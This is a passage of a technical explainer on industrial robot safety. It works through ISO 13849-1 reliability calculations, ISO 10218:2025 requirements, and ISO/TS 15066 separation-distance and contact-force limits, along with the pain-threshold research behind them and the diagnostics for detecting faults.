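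The structure of the circuit limits the performance level (PL) it can reach. ISO 13849-1 sorts structures into categories B, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are unrelated to stop categories 0, 1 and 2. Categories B and 1 are single channels without automatic tests, and reach at most PL b and PL c respectively. Category 2 adds regular automatic tests to a single channel and reaches at most PL d. Categories 3 and 4 keep the safety function working after any single fault, usually by using two channels, and category 4 requires stricter fault detection. In category 2, a failed test should normally stop the machine. Up to PL c, a warning can be enough if the test equipment has no practicable way to stop the machine, for instance because the contacts of the last switch have welded.

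The calculation uses the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTF_D) as its measure of reliability. A part with an MTTF_D of 30 years and a constant failure rate has about a 3% chance of failing dangerously in its first year and a 63% chance of doing so within 30 years. The dangerous failure rates of the parts chained together in a channel add up. With an MTTF_D of 100 years for the scanner, 100 for the control unit and 75 for the drive, the channel's rate is 1/100 + 1/100 + 1/75 = 1/30 per year, so its MTTF_D is 30 years. If a database does not separate dangerous failures from safe ones, Hauke and colleagues assume that half are dangerous.

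The result also depends on what the designer counts. In an example from Hauke and colleagues, opening a guard door stops five drives, but only two of them can hurt a person standing at the door. The calculated failure rate may be too high if all five are included, so they recommend counting only those two. This is reasonable, but it also lets a designer improve the figure by redefining the safety function without changing the machine.

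### What a second channel buys

A single channel with a mean time to dangerous failure (MTTF_D) of 30 years, or 262,800 hours, has about 3.8 dangerous failures per million hours, which corresponds to performance level (PL) b.

Suppose the cell has two such channels, either of which can stop the arm. A technician tests both once a year and repairs any fault. Each channel has about a 1 in 30 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1/30 × 1/30 = 1/900. Nine hundred years is about 7.9 million hours, so the pair fails about 1.3 times per 10 million hours. The rate is λ²T, where λ is one channel's rate of dangerous failure and T is the time between tests. It is 30 times lower than the rate for one channel, and well within PL d.

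Much of the gain from a second channel comes from the tests. Without tests, one channel would have about a 49% chance of failing dangerously over 20 years, the service life that ISO 13849-1 assumes. The chance that both had failed would be about 24%, so the second channel would only halve the risk. With yearly tests and repairs, the chance that both fail between the same two tests at some point in the 20 years is about 2%.

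Hauke and colleagues give minimum test intervals that fit this example. If relays and contactors (heavy-duty relays) cannot be tested more often, a European standard and a recommendation by testing bodies call for testing them at least once a year for PL d with category 3 and at least once a month for PL e.

The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, but a common-cause failure can disable both at once. An overvoltage in a shared power supply, for example, can destroy two controllers even if they are of different designs. If a share β of each channel's dangerous failures has a common cause, this adds β × λ to the pair's failure rate:

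| Share with a common cause | Independent failures | Common-cause failures | Total | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 30 times |
| 2% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 19 times |
| 10% | 1.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 7.5 times |

The middle three columns are in failures per 10 million hours, and rounding explains the small mismatch in the second row. Monthly testing would cut the independent failures to about 0.1 but would not change the common-cause failures. If 2% of failures have a common cause, testing cannot bring the pair's failure rate below 1/50 of a single channel's. At 10%, the limit is 1/10. A third channel would not help if the same event disabled it too.

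Hauke and colleagues go further, writing that a common-cause share of 10% or more wipes out the benefits of redundancy "almost completely". That is an exaggeration in this example, where the pair is still over seven times as good as one channel. The claim is closer to the truth when tests are frequent. With daily tests, two independent channels would be about 11,000 times as good as one, and a 10% common-cause share would reduce this to about 10 times.

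The example assumes that failure rates stay constant, although contacts and brakes wear out. It also assumes that every test finds every fault, that repairs take no time, and that the small overlap between independent and common-cause failures does not matter. ISO 13849-1 bases its tables on a more detailed model, which accounts for the share of dangerous failures that tests detect, so a designer using those tables would get somewhat different figures. The rate counts failures of the stop rather than injuries, since a failure hurts nobody if the cell is empty. The calculation also covers only parts that break. A person detector trained on images could miss a crouching worker even when all its parts work, and their data sheets would not give the rate of such errors.

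### Keeping the channels apart

ISO 13849-1 deals with common-cause failures through a checklist of eight measures worth 100 points in total. Designs in categories 2, 3 and 4 need at least 65 points. A designer gets all of the points for a measure or none.

In the robot cell, she could run the two channels' cables along separate routes (15 points), protect the circuits against overload (15) and electromagnetic interference (25), and allow for heat, vibration and other environmental conditions (10). These add up to exactly 65, so she would not need the 20 points for using different technologies or designs. Two identical channels can therefore pass, even though a mistake in their shared design would affect both. The standard addresses design errors through separate measures but does not quantify their effect.

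The tables behind the standard treat 65 points as equivalent to a common-cause share of 2% by convention rather than measurement. Hauke and colleagues concede that without a detailed failure analysis, the share in a real control system can only be estimated. The calculated figure of 2.0 failures per 10 million hours is therefore less certain than it appears.

### What the 2025 robot standard requires

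The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has become a harmonised standard in Europe since Hartmann and colleagues described it. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Commission published the references to both parts in the EU's Official Journal on 7 September 2026, which gives them harmonised status under the Machinery Directive. ANSI, the American standards body, reports that the matching US national standard is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025.

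The 2011 edition required the safety functions of every industrial robot to reach either PL d with a category 3 structure, or safety integrity level (SIL) 2 with tolerance of one hardware fault. SIL is a parallel scale from another standard, and SIL 2 covers the same range of failure rates as PL d.

The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, give three limits for Class I, all of which a robot has to meet:

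- Its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms.
- The tip of the arm, where the tool is attached, cannot move faster than 250 millimetres per second.
- It cannot exert a force of more than 50 newtons.

These limits apply to what the robot can physically do, so a manufacturer cannot qualify a stronger robot for Class I by limiting it in software. All other robots are in Class II. Hartmann and colleagues report that the standard requires PL d or SIL 2 for Class II, and PL b or SIL 1 for Class I. Lifting a forty-kilogram casting takes far more than 50 newtons, so the arm in the cell is in Class II.

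Part 2 of the standard, which covers the complete cell, sets a default performance level (PL) for each safety function. IBF Solutions lists PL d for the protective stop and PL c for the emergency stop. A designer can choose a different level only after a more thorough risk assessment.

This can make a Class I robot awkward to use, because its own protective stop may reach only PL b when the cell needs PL d. Ferraro and colleagues show that better equipment elsewhere in the chain does not make up for the robot's lower level. If the robot's stop has PL b and the gripper's has PL c, a designer who knows only those levels can claim at most PL b for the combined function. She can add an external safety function or use a robot with a better circuit.

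Hartmann and colleagues also list safety functions that were not in the 2011 edition, including the restart interlock and reset, a monitored standstill, and limits on stopping time and stopping distance. A robot with stopping-time limiting must avoid combinations of speed and load from which it could not stop within a set time. The designer needs that time to decide how far from the arm the scanner must detect a person. For robots without these limiting functions, manufacturers must measure stopping times and distances at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach.

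### Does a robot still need two channels?

Category 3 requires that no single fault disables the safety function. Most designers used two channels to meet this requirement, but Hauke and colleagues note that some single-channel designs can also meet it, for instance by using parts that cannot fail dangerously.

The 2025 edition loosens the rule. Ferraro and colleagues, who worked from the final drafts, report that it also accepts PL d or SIL 2 without category 3 if the rate of dangerous failure is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This allows a category 2 design, with one channel and automatic tests. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two of the automation company's safety specialists before the standard was published, gives the same threshold but lists it only under SIL 2. IBF Solutions says the old blanket rule has largely been abandoned. The foreword to ISO's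 *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) uses the milder phrase "clarifying requirements for functional safety".

ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, written by a member of the standards committee and supplied by the chipmaker Analog Devices, explains the odd-looking threshold. A single channel reaches it with an MTTF_D of 62 years and tests that detect 90% of dangerous failures. A category 3 design whose tests detect only 60% needs an MTTF_D of at least 43 years to reach it. The 2011 edition did not require that much, so it accepted some designs with higher failure rates than the new option allows.

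The committee member argues for the change on the grounds that design errors in complex electronics are a bigger concern than random breakdowns, and that modern chips are more reliable than older mechanical parts and can test themselves more often. Analog Devices sells chips, so it has an interest in this argument, but the point about testing is sound. In category 2, tests should normally be at least 100 times as frequent as demands on the stop. If workers enter the cell six times in an eight-hour shift, the stop must be tested at least every 48 seconds. A contactor could not switch off that often without interrupting the arm's work, but an electronic circuit can test itself many times a second.

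There are two reasons to be cautious about replacing two channels with one well-tested channel. Hauke and colleagues consider it difficult for a category 2 design with external test equipment to detect more than 90% of dangerous failures, so a designer who falls short of 62 years may not be able to make up for it with better tests. The threshold is also a calculated probability, so Hansson's case for the lifeboats applies here too. A second channel of a different design might still stop the arm after a failure that nobody foresaw. Two identical channels offer less of this protection, so replacing them with one loses less.

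### When someone changes the settings

Many limits on a modern robot, such as its maximum speed near people, are software settings. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition requires ways to verify these settings, such as a checksum. A checksum is a short code calculated from the settings, and it changes if anyone alters them. A technician can use it to confirm that the robot has the approved settings, but not that those settings are right. If the designer enters 2,500 millimetres per second instead of 250, the checksum will still match.

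An intruder could also change a setting over the network. The new edition therefore requires manufacturers to carry out a cyber threat assessment. If they find that an attack could make the robot dangerous, they must add protection such as user authentication or encrypted communication. Test pulses and watchdogs do not detect such a change, because every wire, relay and processor still works after an attacker raises the speed limit.

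## How close may a person come, and how hard may a robot touch them?

Even a stop that never fails can come too late. If the scanner in the robot cell detects the worker only when she is beside the arm, the arm will hit her while braking. The designer can deal with this in two ways. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops early enough to halt before a person can reach it. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but only with force and pressure below set limits.

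ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016, gives detailed rules for both methods. A designer can calculate by hand the distance in metres that the first requires and the maximum speed that the second allows.

### How far away must the scanner detect someone?

Suppose the worker walks towards the arm while the arm swings towards her. After she crosses the edge of the scanner's field, the control system needs time to react and the arm needs time to stop. She and the arm keep moving all the while, so the edge has to be far enough out to allow for both movements and for errors in measurement. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the ISO/TS 15066 formula for this protective separation distance:

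S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table applies it to a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second and an arm moving at 1.0. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. In the last column, the arm moves at half that speed and brakes just as hard, so it stops in 0.15 seconds.

| Term | Calculation | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
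| S_h: the worker's travel until the arm has stopped | her speed × (reaction time + stopping time) | 0.64 m | 0.40 m |
| S_r: the arm's travel before it starts to brake | arm speed × reaction time | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| S_s: the arm's stopping distance | half the arm speed × stopping time | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| C: intrusion allowance | fixed | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Z_d: error in the worker's measured position | fixed | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
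| Z_r: error in the arm's position | fixed | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| **Total** | | **1.21 m** | **0.81 m** |

The stopping distance uses half the arm's speed because that is its average speed if it brakes evenly to zero. The intrusion allowance is how far part of a body can get past the edge of the field before the sensor responds. The error in measuring the person's position matters more than the error in measuring the robot's. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* gives the error in a robot's own position as typically 0.1 millimetres, so the 0.02 metres in the table is generous.

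The worker's own movement makes up more than half of the 1.21 metres, while the arm's two terms add only 0.25. Slowing the arm helps mainly because it stops sooner, which gives her less time to walk. Halving its speed saves 0.40 metres, and 0.24 of that comes from her shorter walk. Even an arm that barely moved would need 0.48 metres, since she covers 0.16 during the reaction time and the three fixed terms stay the same. At full speed, every extra tenth of a second of delay between the scanner and the brakes adds 0.26 metres.

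In many cells, the arm slows down when a person enters an outer warning field and stops when they enter the protective field inside it. If the arm in the example drops to half speed in the warning field, its protective field can shrink to 0.81 metres. But the warning field then has to start at about 1.42 metres, not 1.21, because the system may have to react twice, once to slow the arm and once to stop it. A worker who passes 1.1 metres away then slows the arm without stopping it.

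The distance depends heavily on the assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. This is the worst-case walking speed in ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards, according to *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026). A worker who ran at 3 metres per second would need 1.77 metres. The formula ensures only that the arm has stopped by the time a worker reaches it, so she can still walk into it.

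### Light curtains, laser scanners and 3D sensing

The choice of sensor affects the reaction time, the intrusion allowance and the position error, and therefore the distance.

| Sensor | How it detects the worker | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | She interrupts one of a row of parallel beams across the opening | Objects narrower than the gap between beams, and anyone already past the curtain |
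| Laser scanner | A rotating beam measures the distance to her in one flat layer of the cell | Anything above or below that layer, or behind a pallet |
| 3D sensing | Depth cameras or scanners measure her position throughout a volume | Anything hidden behind another object, and surfaces that give bad depth readings |

A light curtain is simple and reacts at a known place, but it can't follow the worker after she crosses it, as a scanner can when nothing blocks its view. The scanner in the robot cell is near the floor, so it detects her shins, and when she leans forward her hand may be most of an arm's length ahead of them. The 0.20 metres in the calculation would suit a sensor that detects the hand. Allowing 0.85 metres for an outstretched arm would raise the protective separation distance from 1.21 to 1.86 metres, which is more than the reduction gained by halving the robot arm's speed.

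3D sensing could solve this by locating the whole body, including the hands. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses several deep-learning methods to find people in the shared space, so that the robot can speed up when every part of them is far enough away. But these sensors also make errors. The LiDAR study lists misaligned scans, the division of space into blocks, and low scanner resolution as sources of error. Depth cameras also struggle at the edges of objects and on reflective surfaces, which are common in a cell full of bright metal castings. The software used by Bajrami and colleagues replaces invalid readings with valid ones from a neighbouring part of the image. That is reasonable for a map of where people tend to stand, but if the neighbouring point is on the wall behind a worker's hand, the hand seems farther away than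 it is.

Using several cameras reduces the blind spots behind objects, although a worker kneeling between the machine tool and the pallet may still be hidden from all of them. The camera system's failure behavior must also meet the performance level of the stop. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* notes that devices often cannot qualify as safety components because of how they work, though technologies that once fell short may qualify some years later.

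### Struck or trapped

If the arm has to work within reach of the worker, the designer cannot rely on separation distance and has to limit the contact instead. ISO/TS 15066 and the 2025 standard distinguish transient contact, in which the arm strikes a part of the body that is free to move away, from quasi-static contact, in which the arm traps a part of the body against something solid, such as the bed of the machine tool. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ISO/TS 15066 counts a contact as transient if it lasts less than half a second, and sets the force and pressure limits at least twice as high as for quasi-static contact, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one.

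Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for twelve regions of the body. Four of them are:

| Body region | Force limit when trapped | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
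| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg |

Stiffness is the force needed to press the tissue in by one millimetre. Effective mass is the mass the robot arm has to push, which can differ from the body part's own mass. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kilograms, but the specification uses 75 because a standing person cannot pull the leg back, so the robot has to move the whole body. For the forearm it uses 2 kilograms instead of 1.4 because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves too.

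### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot's controller can limit its speed before a collision more easily than the force during one, so the specification converts force into speed. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation, which treats the arm and the body part as two masses with a spring between them:

1. The arm, with effective mass m_R, approaches at speed v and touches a body part with mass m_H that is at rest. The tissue at the point of contact acts as a spring of stiffness k.
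2. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, that speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
3. The two masses now have less energy of motion than the arm had before. The difference is ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is called the reduced mass.
4. The compressed tissue stores that energy. A spring pressed with force F stores F² / 2k.
5. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit: v = F_max / √(μk).

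This v is a relative speed, so it includes the person's own movement towards the arm. ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same result by assuming that the collision is perfectly inelastic, so the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues point out that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, before any rebound.

The specification estimates a robot arm's effective mass as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram tool has an effective mass of 12 kilograms. If it strikes a free hand, the reduced mass is 0.6 × 12 / 12.6 = 0.571 kilograms. With a brief-impact limit of 280 newtons and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the maximum speed is 280 / √(0.571 × 75,000), or about 1.35 metres per second. For the chest, the reduced mass is 9.23 kilograms and the stiffness is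 25,000 newtons per metre, which gives a maximum speed of 0.58 metres per second.

A trapped hand cannot move away, however light it is. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite, so that the reduced mass becomes the full 12 kilograms, and using the lower force limit:

| Contact | Reduced mass | Force limit | Maximum relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 0.57 kg | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
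| Chest, free to move | 9.23 kg | 280 N | 0.58 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 12 kg | 140 N | 0.15 m/s |
| Chest, trapped | 12 kg | 140 N | 0.26 m/s |

A free hand tolerates a faster robot arm than the chest does because the hand is so light that the arm knocks it aside. When both are trapped, the chest tolerates the faster arm, because the hand is three times as stiff and its lightness, its only advantage, no longer helps. The speed limit for a trapped hand is one-ninth of the limit for a free one. Designers therefore spend much of their time finding places where the arm could trap somebody and moving the fixtures apart.

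Zanella and colleagues criticise ISO/TS 15066 for leaving the trapped case out of its speed formula. The specification lowers the force limit for a trapped body part but leaves the masses unchanged. A designer who lowered only the force limit for a trapped hand would get 0.68 metres per second, more than four times the figure in the table. Published speeds also depend on whether the hand is treated as trapped or free. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) used the 280-newton limit and the same stiffness for the back of the hand, and arrived at 0.26 metres per second for the UR10e, a commercial arm, and 0.32 for the KUKA iiwa, another. Those speeds make sense only if the hand cannot move, because for a free hand of 0.6 kilograms the formula gives at least 1.32 metres per second, whatever the arm weighs.

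The formula also shows why the arm that loads castings needs its scanner. With 200 kilograms of moving parts and a 40-kilogram casting, its effective mass would be about 140 kilograms. It could move at up to 0.32 metres per second where it might strike a free chest, but only at about 0.04 metres per second where it might trap a hand. A light arm that passes small parts to the worker could reasonably rely on power and force limiting, but the loading arm has to keep its distance from people.

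If the worker walks into the stationary 12-kilogram arm at 1.6 metres per second, their walking speed alone puts the relative speed at nearly three times the limit for the chest. No setting on the robot can prevent that, although padding might soften the impact.

### What the speed formula leaves out

Estimating effective mass as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts is crude, because how heavy an arm feels in a collision depends on its posture and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which this estimate was often too cautious, which reduces output. But in some postures the true effective mass is higher than the estimate, so the calculated speed is too high. A more exact method uses a model of the arm to calculate the mass for each posture and direction, but the model may be wrong, for instance about the load.

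Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use software to reduce a robot arm's apparent mass. Their controller makes the arm yield to a push as a lighter arm would, which raises the permitted speed. In simulations of two arms, it allowed faster movement than conventional controllers within the limits of ISO/TS 15066. However, protection then depends on the controller responding correctly during an impact that lasts a fraction of a second.

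The formula includes only the energy of motion. If the motors keep pushing after the arm has trapped a hand, the force can exceed 140 newtons even if the arm was moving slowly, so the robot must also limit its motor force and release the hand.

Designers need to check pressure separately from force, because 140 newtons from a padded surface the size of a palm is unpleasant, but the same force through the corner of a bracket can break the skin. If the pressure limit for some part of the body is 100 newtons per square centimetre, a contact area of one square centimetre allows a force of 100 newtons. Halving the area reduces the permitted force to 50 newtons and also halves the permitted speed. Fitting a gripper with narrow fingers can therefore remove most of the benefit of a smooth arm.

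### How researchers measured pain

These limits mark the point at which pressure begins to hurt. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* that there are no accurate data on the threshold for mild injury, partly because it would be unethical to injure people to measure it. Pain starts at lower loads than injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone.

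Part of the data behind the limits in ISO/TS 15066 comes from the University of Mainz, where researchers slowly pressed a probe against 29 sites on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they reported pain. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* that, because of this test method, the resulting pressure limits apply only when a fairly sharp part of a robot clamps the body. The limits for impacts and blunt contact came from a literature survey. Behrens and colleagues describe those figures as unverified, and therefore call most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 preliminary.

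One study of pain thresholds tested 112 people at 28 sites on the body. For clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a contact piece into the skin at one millimetre per second, and the subject used a handheld switch to release it at the first slight pain. For impacts, a pendulum struck the same spot, usually 0.05 metres per second faster each time, until the subject said that it hurt. The subjects wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense up before a blow. Physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because of the nerves nearby. The pain thresholds of men and women differed in some regions of the body, and the study includes a statistical model that designers can use to calculate a limit for a given mix of workers.

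The differences between individuals are larger still. Park and colleagues tested 90 Korean men at 15 sites, with a probe of about two square centimetres. On the back of the hand, the average threshold was 196 newtons per square centimetre, but the most sensitive man reported pain at 74 and the least sensitive at 429. At the neck muscle, thresholds ranged from 24 to 447. Men under thirty had lower thresholds than older men at every site, although the difference was under 3% on the forehead, finger pad and back of the hand. The researchers took 4,050 photographs of the skin after the tests. Many showed dents or redness, and four showed scratches, but no mark lasted until the next day. This supports the idea that pain comes before injury, at least for slow pressure on healthy men.

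Any single limit will therefore be too high for some people. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested impacts on 37 people and compared the 75th percentile of their thresholds with the results of earlier studies. At a force set by that percentile, three-quarters of the subjects would already have felt pain. Results varied considerably between studies because each had used different contact conditions. Studies also define the threshold differently. Park and colleagues told their subjects to stop at 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, whereas Behrens and colleagues asked for the first slight pain. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) measured the onset of pain and the most pain that subjects could bear separately in 40 men.

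The limits are still useful, but designers should be wary of treating them as precise. The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so if a worker's threshold is half the assumed one, the safe speed is also half. In Park and colleagues' data, one man in twenty had a threshold on the back of the hand of about half the average or less. The experiments involved healthy adults, and *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* warns that the limits do not carry over to children, elderly people or patients.

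### What the 2025 standard did with the limits

Part 2 of the 2025 robot standard includes most of ISO/TS 15066 and splits the calculations across three annexes. Hartmann and colleagues report that Annex L, which contains the formula for the protective separation distance, is normative, so anyone claiming to follow the standard must follow the annex. Annex M contains the force and pressure limits, and Annex N contains the method for measuring them. Both are informative, or advisory, but the main text refers to Annex M for setting up power and force limiting and requires force and pressure measurements when someone validates the finished application. In practice, an integrator would find it hard to justify ignoring the limits.

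Zanella and colleagues note that Annex M keeps the 2016 limits unchanged. The main robot standard thus includes figures that Behrens and colleagues had called preliminary in a study published three years earlier. Keeping the limits has some merit, since manufacturers have designed equipment around them and the newer studies do not agree on replacements. But moving them from a technical specification to a standard gave them more authority without adding evidence.

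The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". The harm an arm can do depends on the tool, the workpiece, the speed and whatever stands nearby, even if the arm itself is light, with rounded edges and sensitive joints. Those rounded edges give little protection when the arm is holding a freshly cut bracket with sharp edges. According to Zanella and colleagues, the old term encouraged people to believe that such robots were safe by design, which led to inadequate protective measures. Under the new wording, the integrator has to show that the whole application is safe, including the gripper and the part it holds.

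The standard's scope matches the limits of the pain data. ISO (2025) excludes medical robots, service robots that the public can access, and any place where the public or non-working adults can enter. It therefore doesn't cover a robot arm that serves coffee at a railway station, even if a factory uses the same model.

Hartmann and colleagues expect that speed and separation monitoring or an ordinary fence will often remain the better choice where speed matters. The worked examples support this, because the 12-kilogram arm can move at 1.0 metre per second when the worker is 1.21 metres away but has to slow to 0.15 metres per second wherever it could trap her hand.

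### Steering an arm with virtual springs

A worker who shares a table with a robot is almost always inside the protective separation distance. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026) tried to make such close work possible without planning the robot's path. Their controller simulates a spring that pulls the gripper towards its target and others that push it away from hands, obstacles and other robots. A simulated arm moves under these forces, and the real arm copies it. The spring between gripper and hand pushes hardest at a chosen distance and more weakly beyond it. An optional damper resists only when the hand and gripper are approaching each other, so they can still come close at low speed.

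In the separation tests, one UR5 arm was programmed to stay over the middle of a grid of sixteen squares, 24 centimetres on a side, while a person filled the grid with small blocks. A camera tracked 21 points on the person's hand ten times a second. The researchers compared four spring settings, and one setting with the damper added, in five trials each with different participants.

They also calculated a protective separation distance for this set-up. They assumed a hand speed of 0.8 metres per second, an arm speed of 0.3, a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15, and arrived at 0.35 metres. The robot did not keep to it:

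| Setting | Average closest distance | Average time closer than 0.35 m |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline spring | 21.8 cm | 4.6 s |
| Stronger spring | 24.4 cm | 2.3 s |
| Longer-range spring | 24.8 cm | 0.9 s |
| Stronger and longer-range spring | 30.0 cm | 0.5 s |
| Baseline spring with damper | 19.9 cm | 4.1 s |

These periods are short compared with the trials, which each lasted more than a minute, and the results show that tuning the springs can reduce them. Under speed and separation monitoring, though, the robot must stop before a person gets closer than the protective distance, so an average of half a second inside it is still a breach. The best setting also gave the most variable distances, because it helped less with fast-moving participants, who most need the protection.

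The 0.35 metre figure is not cautious either. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small, but that is half the usual walking speed, and people can reach for a falling block faster than they walk. At 1.6 metres per second, with everything else unchanged, the distance becomes 0.53 metres. The reaction time also looks optimistic. It is set at 0.08 seconds, but the camera updates the position of the hand only every 0.1 seconds. Also adding one camera interval brings the distance to 0.72 metres, more than twice the original figure and about three times the width of the grid. The measurements ran from the gripper to the nearest tracked point on the hand, so they leave out the person's elbow and head and the robot's other joints.

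Zhang and colleagues might do better to defend their design as power and force limiting. At their assumed speeds, the hand and arm would meet at no more than 1.1 metres per second, which is below the limit for a brief impact on a free hand. But if the arm could trap a hand against the table, 0.3 metres per second would still be too fast unless the arm were far lighter than the 12-kilogram one in the example. Zhang and colleagues cap the virtual forces in the simulation but report no measurements of real contact forces, which the standard requires.

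The same paper claims to have cut the chance of robots getting stuck from up to 61.2% to zero. The first figure is the calculated probability that the straight-line paths of three robots cross, assuming every crossing leads to a deadlock. The zero comes from runs in which the robots negotiated which should go first. This result is useful for coordinating robots, but it has little bearing on the safety of the person at the table.

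### Can past occupancy justify a smaller zone?

Bajrami and colleagues started from a 2025 survey in which 75% of German system integrators, the firms that install robots, said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. A large protective field lets the arm move fast but stops it whenever somebody walks past on the way to another machine. A small field causes fewer stops, but the arm has to move more slowly or brake harder. The better choice depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is first set up.

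The method uses a camera unit to watch the cell for several shifts, find 18 points on each person's body, and project each person's position onto the floor plan. Software also classifies whether a person is working at the cell or only passing. The method then replays the recorded paths against a set of possible scanner fields, counts the stops each would have caused, and weighs the time lost to stops against the time lost to slower movement. The output is a recommendation to a safety engineer. The camera has no connection to the stop circuit, so a tracking error can lead to bad advice but cannot disable the scanner.

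The researchers tried this in two working cells at two companies. In one, they used the method to propose reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, or by nearly 18%. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells during the test period. The paper does not explain how the companies measured productivity or what they compared it with, and Bajrami and colleagues call their figures indicative because there were only two cells. Confidentiality agreements kept most of the underlying data private.

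The method stays conservative about human speed. Every field it considers has to satisfy the distance formula with a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, even in corners where the camera never detected anyone. A smaller field can satisfy the formula only if something else changes, such as the robot's speed or stopping time. In the robot cell, cutting 1.21 metres by the same proportion gives about 1.00 metre. The arm could then move at only 0.75 metres per second, or would have to stop from full speed in 0.2 seconds instead of 0.3. With a forty-kilogram casting in the gripper, harder braking may not be possible. It is harder to judge whether 1.435 metres was enough in the real cell, because the paper does not give the cell's reaction time, braking rate or intrusion allowance.

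Occupancy data can therefore help a designer choose among fields that meet the formula's minimum size, but they cannot show that a smaller field would be safe. The paper comes close to suggesting that they can when it describes worst-case fields as reserving space that people seldom enter. Suppose the camera records ten eight-hour shifts and nobody steps into a certain corner. If people enter at random at a steady rate, those 80 hours are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with someone entering as often as every 27 hours on average. A year of recordings would tighten the estimate, but it would hold only while people behaved the same way. A new worker, a jammed pallet or a blocked aisle can change where people walk. So can the smaller field itself, because people soon learn that they can walk closer to the arm without stopping it.

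The two companies were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. The researchers found no other companies willing to take part. They conclude that the method would be most useful while a cell is being planned, but they also found that traffic differed so much between similar cells that a good field for one might not suit another. A planner has no traffic to record around a cell that does not exist yet, so they would have to begin with the full worst-case field and accept a second risk assessment later.

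## When should a machine report a fault, and to whom?

Suppose one of the two output wires from the robot cell's scanner fails while the other still works. Once the control system detects the fault, it could stop the arm at once, keep it running for a while with a warning lamp lit, or let it carry on as normal and log the fault for the next service. The right choice depends mostly on how soon the fault could hurt somebody and whether the person who gets the message can act on it before then.

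### How a machine finds its own faults

The test pulses on the scanner's wires and the torque test on the brakes are self-tests, which give a part a task with a known answer. In a memory test, for example, a processor writes a pattern to a memory cell and reads it back. A self-test detects only the kinds of fault its designer thought of.

The control unit can check two sensors by comparing their readings, much as the paired processors check each other. If one sensor measures a joint's angle as 30 degrees and the other as 35, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong, so the control unit normally has to stop the arm. Comparison can't detect an error that affects both sensors equally.

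A plausibility check compares a reading with what is physically possible, or with other readings. A joint cannot turn 90 degrees in a millisecond, and a gripper cannot be fully closed around a casting ten centimetres wide. This check misses readings that are wrong but believable, such as a distance of 2.0 metres to a worker who is 1.5 metres away.

One action can also hide a fault that another has just revealed. IFA (2017), the research institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, warns that this can happen with switches wired in series. If the fence had two gates, each with a switch in both channels, a contact on gate A could stick closed. Opening that gate would then interrupt only one channel, and the control unit would register the mismatch. If someone then opened gate B as well, both channels would be interrupted, the mismatch would disappear, and a simple control unit might accept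 a reset despite the fault.

IFA wants tests to run automatically wherever possible, because people often neglect manual ones through laziness, work pressure or poor information. Electronics that can test themselves without interrupting production should do so at least once a shift in category 3 and once an hour in category 4.

### What diagnostic coverage measures

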